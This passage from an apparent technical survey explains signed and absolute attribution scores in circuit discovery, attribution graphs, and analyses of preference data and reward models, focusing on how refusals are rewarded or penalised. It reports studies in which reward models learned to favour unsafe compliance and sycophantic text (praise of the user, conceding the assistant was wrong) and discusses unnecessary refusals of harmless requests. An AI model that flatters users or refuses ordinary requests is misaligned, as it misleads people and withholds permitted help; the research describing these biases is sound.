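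(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the normal and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss L with respect to the input of v. The loss is usually the logit difference with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge should hurt performance.

If u's output falls from 2 to 0 and the slope is −0.5, the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = +1, so the edge helps. If the slope is +0.5, the score is −1, so the edge works against the answer. The score estimates the effect of an intervention, and its sign is meaningful as long as the sign of the loss is.

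The estimate relies on the slope at a single point. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this rules out KL divergence. The original model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero and every edge scores zero. Their variant, EAP-IG, uses the idea behind integrated gradients and averages the slope over several blends of the normal and corrupted prompts. Five blends were enough in practice.

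After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues chose which to keep by absolute score. They acknowledge that choosing the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs the task better, but it would leave out parts that matter because they make performance worse. They wanted a circuit that behaves like the model, including whatever hurts its performance. Selecting by absolute score loses little information about sign, because each edge still has its signed score afterward.

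### Two scores for two goals

The choice between signed and absolute ranking became explicit in a benchmark of circuit-finding methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, noticed that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted every part with a real effect, good or bad. The benchmark scores a circuit C by

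f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as well as the model, and a value above 1 means that it performs better.

Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best.

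A model with four edges shows how different rankings score well on the two measures. Suppose the edges contribute +3, −2, +1 and +0.5 to the logit difference, the effects are additive, for a total of 2.5, and m(∅) is 0.

| Edges kept | f, ranked by score | f, ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 | 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 | 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8 | 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 |
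| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average f (like CPR) | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Average distance from 1 (like CMD) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Ranking edges by signed score adds the harmful edge last and does better on CPR. Ranking by absolute score does better on CMD, although its two-edge circuit matches the model poorly because it includes the large negative edge before enough positive ones.

In the benchmark's comparison, EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. On the task with two names, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 for four language models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. It did worse on difficult science questions, where its CMD for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.22 and plain edge attribution patching did slightly better with 0.18.

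*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), a competition entry based on the benchmark, reports CPR for circuits built from EAP-IG scores. On the task with two names, the standard method reached 2.49 for GPT-2 small and 5.62 for Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over all circuit sizes, the Gemma circuits therefore favoured the right name more than five times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits help find what supports a behaviour, but they would be a bad guide to how strongly the full model shows it.

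### Edges that change sign

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the signs were reliable. They drew ten random samples from the training data, with replacement, and calculated every edge's score on each. In GPT-2 small on the task with two names, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. Both percentages leave out edges whose average score was at most one millionth in magnitude.

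These rates measure disagreement between samples, not error. An edge's sign can be stable and still be wrong if the gradient estimate is poor. The figures also don't show how much the unstable edges matter, and an edge with an average near zero will change sign more easily than a strong one.

To filter out the unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for each edge's average score and kept the edge only if the whole interval lay on one side of a threshold. The table shows the effect of this filter alone on validation data.

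| Task and model | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Two names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Two names, Gemma-2 2B | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

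CPR improved in all six settings, as expected if the filter removes edges that only seemed to help. CMD got worse in four of the six, dramatically in two, possibly because edges with uncertain signs still affect the output, so a circuit without them behaves less like the model. On the test data, the researchers combined the filter with a better procedure for assembling the circuit, and CPR improved in four of six settings.

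A different remedy for CMD fills a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then chooses the rest by absolute score. In the example with four edges, this would stop the −2 edge from entering too early. Used alone, it improved CMD in three of six settings on the validation data, and the share had to be tuned for each model and task.

### How much a circuit depends on the data and the test

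Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages slopes. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, as if the activation had changed by the same amount at every step. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the activation's actual change at that step.

EAP-IG and CEAP can give scores with opposite signs. Suppose an activation rises by 1.8 in the first of two steps, where the slope is +1, and by 0.2 in the second, where the slope is −2. EAP-IG would multiply the total rise by the average slope, giving 2 × (−0.5) = −1. CEAP would multiply each rise by its own slope and add the results, giving 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +1.4. This equals the actual change in the output if the output depends only on this activation.

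Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models and three tasks. They found circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts and measured how many edges the circuits shared. The overlap was at least as high as with EAP-IG. They still ranked edges by absolute score, and the overlap measure ignores signs, so the experiment doesn't show whether CEAP also makes the signs more stable.

CEAP couldn't solve a problem caused by rewording the prompts. When GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Most studies average an edge's score over several templates before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps with one wording and hurts with another could score close to zero, as refusal did in Reward C, and drop out of the circuit.

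A circuit's faithfulness score also does not settle whether the circuit is the right one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two removed parts of the model in exactly the same way. Seemingly minor choices, such as whether to patch whole parts or single connections, often changed the scores a lot.

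In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four search methods had found on four tasks. The better circuit in each pair was the one that more closely reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, which for three of the tasks meant giving the same answers as the model, including its mistakes. KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

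Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a large one may not. But Geng and colleagues also attribute some of it to the test, which feeds the circuit replacement signals it would never receive in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of the 100 persistent errors they selected for this experiment. Similar errors occurred with logit difference, so using a signed measure doesn't prevent them.

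### Attribution graphs and missing inhibition

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) draws a separate graph for each prompt. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. The graph's nodes are the features active on that prompt, the prompt's words and the most likely next words. Each edge has a signed weight that shows whether the source raises or lowers the target's input.

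A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it by influence, and this step ignores the signs. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and the surviving edges get their signs back.

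This keeps strong inhibitors in the graph, as ranking by absolute score does. But a feature whose positive and negative paths cancel can still get a large influence score, as with temperature in Garson's algorithm. A reader has to follow the signed edges to see the cancellation.

The graphs can also miss inhibition before any pruning, a limitation the researchers list. Only active features become nodes, so if one feature completely suppresses another, the graph has no edge showing the suppression. Adding every inactive feature would make the graph unmanageably large, so the researchers suggest comparing prompts on which a feature is active with prompts on which it isn't.

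A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer some questions. Features for saying that it can't answer are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The "can't answer" features appear in the graph for a question about an invented person. They are inactive when the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so that graph alone can't show that suppressing them contributed to the model's answer.

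## Human preference data that penalise refusals

How readily a language model refuses requests depends partly on the human preference data it is trained on. This data usually consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person chose one and rejected the other. If refusals tend to be rejected, a reward model trained on the pairs will learn to give them lower scores. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding out what such a dataset favours before anyone trains on it. They applied it to seven public datasets and gave each feature a signed effect, and the sign for refusals differed between datasets.

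### From response pairs to signed effects

The first step identifies how the two responses in a pair, A and B, tend to differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract B's list from A's. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 features because larger autoencoders mostly learned redundant ones, and about four features are active for a typical pair.

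The features are two-sided, like those of AbsTopK. A positive value z means that response A has more of the feature, a negative value means that response B has more, and zero means that neither has it. When Movva and colleagues tried one-sided features, the autoencoder tended to learn the same concept twice, once for each response.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with z. The correlation is signed, so a description of the wrong end of a feature would make it negative.

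Only the third step uses people's choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses. People often favour longer answers and refusals tend to be short, so without the length term, the coefficient for refusal would include some of the effect of length.

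The sign of z shows which response has the feature, and the sign of β shows whether responses with the feature tend to win. Swapping A and B reverses both z and the outcome, so β stays the same. Defining the feature as its opposite, such as "answers the request" instead of "refuses the request", reverses the sign of β.

Movva and colleagues also convert each effect into a change in win rate. This is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when response B has more, holding the difference in length constant. They put the responses in random order, so an effect of −31 percentage points means the response with the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and the other wins 65%.

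### Opposite signs for refusal

The −31-point figure is the effect of refusing in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote for which of two models' answers they prefer. It was the largest effect in the dataset. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, the corresponding feature was engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them, and its effect was −14 points.

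The table adds three more datasets. The last column converts each effect into an approximate win rate for the response that refuses.

| Dataset | Feature, as described | Effect (points) | Win rate of the refusing response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 67% |
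| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that break content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 45% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 28% |

The effects for LMArena and HH-RLHF are both negative, so someone who compared only the signs without reading the descriptions would think the two datasets agreed. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) avoids this problem by naming both ends of every dimension. Its privacy dimension, for example, runs from "Public" to "Private".

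Dropping the signs would hide the disagreement between the datasets. Refusal has the largest effect of the 22 features in LMArena, and engaging with violent or illegal requests ties for the largest of the 24 in HH-RLHF, so a ranking by absolute coefficient would show refusal as important in both. A developer who combined the datasets on that basis would train a model on contradictory signals.

The comparison is inexact because the two features came from separate autoencoders and cover different requests. Movva and colleagues confirmed that large values of the LMArena feature correspond to correct refusals of toxic requests, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. But the four examples they print all ask for fiction with sexual, bodily or macabre content. The HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime, so part of the reversal may come from the difference in requests.

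Three of the five largest effects in LMArena were potentially unsafe, including the effect of refusing and a 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual descriptions. This penalty remained when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and also when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain it.

Those explicit refusals appeared in only 8.8% of pairs, but the refusal feature was active in 16%. Nearly half of the pairs where the feature was active therefore contained no explicit refusal, so the effect of −31 points must partly reflect softer ways of declining.

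### Two opposite effects in one dataset

HH-RLHF also penalises evasiveness. Deflecting or expressing uncertainty instead of answering directly had an effect of −14 points, the same as engaging with violent or illegal requests. PKU-SafeRLHF has a similar split, where giving a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing had an effect of +9 points. These datasets resemble Reward C, which favoured refusing harmful requests and penalised refusing harmless ones.

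If annotators reward some refusals and penalise others, a single measure of refusal could average out the two effects. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) classified 72% to 73% of responses in HH-RLHF as refusals, with almost no difference between chosen and rejected responses, and concluded that refusal alone does not introduce a strong bias. But the rates could also be nearly equal because the two effects cancelled out. The rates are so high that the measure probably also counts many responses that are not refusals.

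Oprea and Bâra also added the refusal indicator to a reward model that otherwise used only text. This raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, which suggests the indicator carried some information about people's choices. The model learns a signed weight for refusal, but the paper reports only the AUC improvement, which doesn't show whether refusal made people more or less likely to prefer a response.

Some datasets can't show whether annotators favour or penalise refusals. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues describe for Community Alignment concerns refusal. The dataset's creators prompted one model to write four responses with diverse values, so the responses differ more in content than in whether they answer. PRISM gave annotators the same instructions but drew responses from 21 models, and these responses often differed in whether they engaged with the question. The lack of a refusal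 effect in Community Alignment therefore doesn't mean that its annotators were neutral about refusals.

### Jokes, informality and criticism

Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features to compare across five datasets. For 10,000 response pairs from each dataset, they asked a language model which response showed more of each feature. Plain refusal was not one of the 12, so the evidence for the reversal for refusals comes from the separate analyses.

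Several other features did change sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, but it had the largest negative effect of any shared feature in PRISM. Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, which Community Alignment annotators disfavoured.

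People consistently favoured answers that were direct and relevant, and that used structured formatting rather than plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset.

### Reversing the labels on unsafe choices

To test the sign of the LMArena refusal effect, Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses, so that the refusal became the preferred one. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data and evaluated it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

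| Training data | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original LMArena labels | 8.9% |
| 1,000 labels reversed | 46.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

A reward model that had learned nothing about safety would score about 25%. The original score was far below that, so this model had learned to favour unsafe responses. Its safety accuracy rose as the researchers reversed more labels, whereas it should have fallen if the refusal effect had really been positive. Its performance on other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

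This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the effect on a new model. However, the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the experiment covered only one dataset and one benchmark. Reversing labels could also teach a model to favour refusals of harmless requests, which would need a separate test. Training on data with the same 1,000 pairs removed would show how much of the gain came from reversing the preference and how much from no longer learning the old one.

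The same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of language models, and a model's position depended noticeably on whether a refusal counted as a loss. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

### Irrelevant topics and divided annotators

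The regression coefficients are associations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features caused people's choices, although a reward model can learn from a feature whether or not it did. They fitted each feature separately and controlled only for length, so a feature's coefficient can include the effects of anything else that tends to occur with it. For example, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate in LMArena by 19 points, and refusals seldom have them, so the coefficient for refusals may partly reflect missing formatting. Rewriting a response so that only the refusal changes would test the effect of refusing more directly.

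The clearest example of a misleading association comes from Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators disliked sustainability advice they hadn't asked for. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got a suggestion to choose a host that uses renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

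The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, so the negative sign is correct for these pairs but could be wrong for a question about the environment. A reward model might still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a student choosing a university. A student who chooses Brown over Penn State probably prefers small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for names early in the alphabet. Standard preference models treat both explanations as equally plausible. The method Wojtowicz and colleagues propose states its inferences in words and lets people correct them. In experiments with about 450 participants each, on moral dilemmas and films, restricting the model to named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and participants' corrections improved them further. An annotator could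 use such a system to reject the inference that they dislike sustainability.

An average effect can also hide disagreement between people. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each effect in Community Alignment varied between annotators. For paragraphs instead of lists, the average coefficient was −0.37 and the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42. They estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, despite the strong average preference for lists. For sustainability, the average was −0.28 and the standard deviation was 0.22. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about 10% of annotators favoured responses that mentioned it. They did not do this analysis for LMArena, so their results don't show how much voters there disagreed about refusals.

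The signs are also better supported in some datasets than in others. In LMArena, the features achieved 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, measured by AUC, but in HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%. The list of effects therefore leaves out most of what a reward model could learn from HH-RLHF.

One of the paper's checks supports its choice of features but not their signs, because the check ignores direction. Some Community Alignment annotators gave written reasons for choosing a response, and in 60.4% of 5,000 cases a language model matched the explanation to at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. But the model was instructed to consider only relevance, so the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match even if the annotator had liked a discussion of AI.

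### Refusal in other studies of preferences

Signed coefficients for refusal are rare elsewhere. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used a similar regression on HH-RLHF and a Reddit-style question-and-answer dataset, but its 13 preselected features did not include refusal. The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) includes an unsigned result. The model's response strategy accounted for about 22% of the variance in how ethically appropriate people found a response, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%.

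Comparing win rates shows the sign of an effect without a regression. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those due to technical limits, and applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

| Type of response | Win rate overall | Win rate against a normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | |
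| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The normal rate is below 50%, presumably because voters can also declare a tie. These results agree with the negative sign that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena. Voters objected more to ethical refusals than to technical ones. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

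The penalty also depends on who judges the responses. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A developer who replaces human votes with a model's judgments could therefore change the size of the refusal penalty in the data, and possibly its sign.

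*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how a refusal in the first response affects whether the user sends another message. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, because it chooses its words partly at random. Kireyev used this variation to compare conversations in public chat logs that opened with nearly identical requests. The main analysis covered 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

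The simple association was sometimes much larger than the adjusted estimate for the same model. For Koala-13B, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted estimate was only 3 points and not statistically significant. Models refuse risky requests more often, and the people who make those requests are less likely to continue whatever the model does. Preference pairs avoid this particular problem because both responses are to the same prompt.

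Kireyev's only sizeable positive estimate was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where refusals appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8 percentage points, with a wide margin of error that included zero. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the original request, so sending another message didn't mean that users liked being refused.

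## Reading direction from inside a reward model

Preference data show which responses people tended to choose, but a reward model trained on the data may not learn exactly those preferences, so finding out what it learned requires examining the model itself. Reward models suit this analysis because their last step is a weighted sum in which every term has a sign. Researchers have used these sums to explain scores and correct biases. However, we found only one study that compared the signed terms with activation patching, and it took absolute values first, which removed the signs.

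### The reward as a weighted sum

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last step, which scores every possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. If h is the list of activations at the end of the response, the reward is

r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of learned reward weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that organises all its tools around w.

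In a transformer, the standard design for language models, h is itself a sum. The model starts with an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents the current word. Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads, a, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), m, which is a small network that processes each position separately. Multiplying every part by w gives

r = w · e + Σ over layers (w · a + w · m) + b

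Each term is one part's contribution to the reward, measured against a baseline where that part outputs zero.

For example, suppose a one-layer model has two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and scores two answers to a dangerous request.

| Part | Output for refusal | Contribution | Output for compliance | Contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | +2 | (1, 0) | +2 | 0 |
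| Attention | (1, 1) | +1 | (0, 1) | −1 | +2 |
| MLP | (0, 2) | −2 | (1, 1) | +1 | −3 |
| Total | (2, 3) | +1 | (2, 2) | +2 | −1 |

The model scores the refusal 1 point lower than the other answer. The attention heads raise the refusal's score by 2 points relative to the other answer, but the MLP lowers it by 3. The embedding makes the largest positive contribution to the refusal's score, but it contributes just as much to the other answer's, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the differences in contributions between two responses are more informative than the contributions to a single score.

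The same calculation works for sparse autoencoder features. If a feature has strength f and direction d, it contributes f × (w · d) to the reward. In the usual designs f is never negative, so the sign of w · d shows whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. An analyst can calculate this sign without running the model again. For an axis v without labelled ends, the sign of w · v shows which end gets the higher reward, but not which end is refusal.

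### Normalisation and later layers

Many models rescale the final activations before the weighted sum. Llama models, for instance, divide them all by a measure of their overall size. The divisor is positive and the same for every part, so it doesn't change any signs within one response, but it can change the sign of a difference between two responses. Suppose a part contributes 1.0 to one response and 0.9 to the other before rescaling. If the divisors are 2 and 1.5, the contributions become 0.5 and 0.6, and the part now contributes more to the second response. Nadaf's library leaves this step out of its projections to keep them simple.

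A larger problem is that the projection captures only each part's direct effect on the sum. A feature halfway through the network also influences every layer after it. For example, a feature for dangerous requests might have a small positive projection on the reward weights but also trigger a later MLP that subtracts 2 points. Removing the feature would then raise the reward, even though its projection is positive. The sign of the projection is therefore most reliable for parts near the output.

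### Features that raise and lower the score

Removing a feature and rerunning the model captures these indirect effects. In 2024, researchers did this with an open-source reward model of about 7 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of its layers and studied the 2,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the largest reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses.

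They first estimated every feature's effect from gradients, averaged over four steps as in integrated gradients. They then removed each of the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and measured the actual change in reward. One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02. The reward of the rejected response didn't change because the feature wasn't active there.

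The researchers also wrote new text to check what the features meant. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its reward, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. Removing the matching features reduced these gains but usually didn't eliminate them, so other parts of the model must also have responded to the text. Some features for famous names and films failed this check, because the researchers couldn't use them to write text that scored higher.

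Web addresses lowered the reward so much that an answer with a made-up address scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. A likely reason is that in HH-RLHF's training data, 940 pairs have a secure web address only in the rejected response, while 199 have one only in the chosen response. The model's penalty has the same sign as this association, but it would make the model misrank many of those 199 pairs if nothing else outweighed it. The study covered one model and only the pairs with extreme gaps, so it doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary scoring these features explain.

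### SAFER and the sign of an association

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, took the signs of features from the preference data instead of the reward. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through each model. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

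s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive s means the feature is more active in chosen responses.

Shi and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute value of s and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the top ones for relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features with the highest rating. The ranking ignores the sign of s, but the next step used it to treat features with a positive s as safe and those with a negative s as unsafe. They scored each response by subtracting the total activation of its unsafe features from that of its safe features and dividing by the response's length. A preference pair's safety score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

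The sign of s reflects an association that depends on what the annotators preferred. If most annotators had voted against refusals, as LMArena users did, refusal features would have had a negative s, and SAFER would have counted refusing as unsafe.

### A harmful-content feature with a positive sign

The top-ranked feature, number 1472, shows why such a sign must be interpreted carefully. GPT-4o described the feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s is +0.59, which means it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. A reader might conclude from the label and sign that the reward model rewards harmful content.

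More likely, the label describes a topic but not the response's attitude to it. A refusal that explains why a request is discriminatory also discusses discrimination. The highest safety rating doesn't distinguish the two cases, because GPT-4o's instructions gave both unsafe content and refusals as examples of what deserves a 5. Some chosen responses are themselves harmful. In one pair that Shi and colleagues print, both responses explain how to commit fraud on online marketplaces. Length is a less likely explanation. The activation totals aren't adjusted for length, but for length alone to produce this score, chosen responses would have to be almost four times as long as rejected ones.

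Feature 11702 has the opposite mismatch. Its title is "harmful or unsafe content", but both GPT-4o and a human annotator described it as active in text about avoiding violence and harm. Its s is negative. In one example, a user asks for tips on a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the chosen response gives tips and the rejected one refuses. The feature may therefore respond to unnecessary caution, which SAFER would count as unsafe.

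Even with a perfect label, the sign of s wouldn't show whether the feature raises the reward. Suppose a model calculates

reward = 2 × refusal − 1 × harmful topic

A chosen response that refuses and explains the harm might have a value of 1 for both features and score 1. A rejected response that complies without comment might have a value of 0.2 for the harmful-topic feature and 0 for the other, and score −0.2. The harmful-topic feature lowers the reward even though it is five times as active in the chosen response. Shi and colleagues write that the reward model scored one response about class prejudice higher because feature 1472 was strongly active, but they did not change that feature and rerun the model.

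They did run such a test on feature 3389, which responds to refusals and to text discouraging violence and hate speech. Multiplying its activation by 5 raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. This supports the interpretation that the feature raises the reward for safe responses. The averages don't include rejected responses, so they don't show how much the model's preferences changed.

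### Cleaning the training data

Shi and colleagues used the safety scores to find preference pairs that might be mislabeled. They removed the pairs with the lowest scores, trained new reward models on the rest, and measured accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench benchmark. For comparison, they removed the same number of pairs at random or according to the difference in reward between the two responses.

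| Pairs removed | 1B: SAFER | 1B: random | 1B: reward gap | 3B: SAFER | 3B: random | 3B: reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 92.57 | 92.70 | 95.41 | 94.59 | 95.36 |
| 4% | 94.20 | 92.97 | 92.84 | 96.46 | 94.32 | 94.46 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 92.03 | 92.16 | 95.56 | 94.73 | 94.73 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 92.84 | 92.99 | 95.95 | 94.73 | 94.81 |
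| 10% | 93.42 | 91.22 | 92.16 | 95.76 | 94.05 | 94.32 |

SAFER did best at every level, with gains of up to 1.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Chat performance stayed about the same. Ranking the pairs by GPT-4o-mini's ratings raised the smaller model's safety accuracy by at most about half a point.

The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Removing pairs at random gave the smaller model accuracies from 91.22% to 92.97%. In another comparison, the paper reports different SAFER results for 8% (92.86% and 94.83%), which would put the larger model slightly below its original accuracy.

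Cleaning tests the signs as a group, since reversing all of them would remove the pairs that agree most strongly with the dataset's usual preference for safe responses. It can't show whether feature 1472 has the right sign, because 31 other features also affect each score.

### SARM and the sign of a weight

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model. Their design, called SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama model, passes the activations at the end of the response through a sparse autoencoder's encoder, and discards the later layers. The reward is

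r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is a learned weight that can be positive or negative. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's.

This removes most of the ambiguity about direction. For an active feature, the weight wᵢ is the slope of the reward with respect to the activation zᵢ, and zᵢwᵢ is the feature's contribution relative to being inactive. Setting the feature to zero changes the reward by exactly −zᵢwᵢ, because no later layer can alter the effect. SARM's signs are part of the calculation that produces the reward, unlike SAFER's, which come from the data.

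Zhang and colleagues labelled the features with GPT-4o and sorted them by whether their activation was associated with preferred or dispreferred responses. All ten features they print have weights with the same sign as this association. For example, "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.000706 and "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877. But these are selected examples from tens of thousands of features, and the paper doesn't report how often the signs disagree. Some disagreement is likely, because a feature can get a negative weight for cancelling part of another feature, as in the probe for harmful requests that also responded to length.

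The labels can still mislead. The examples for the feature labeled "ethical considerations" include a polite invitation to ask more questions. In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show a profanity feature that responds both to a foul-mouthed robot and to someone deciding to stop swearing. A penalty on that feature would lower both texts' scores. A feature's meaning may also change, because the autoencoder's encoder stays fixed while the layers below it continue to train.

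To test whether they could control the model, Zhang and colleagues used SAFER's score to find the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards of chosen responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of other rewards barely changed. Increasing a positive weight can only raise the reward when the feature is active, so the result is informative only about where the feature was active. However, the comparison group combined rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, so it could hide an increase for unsafe responses.

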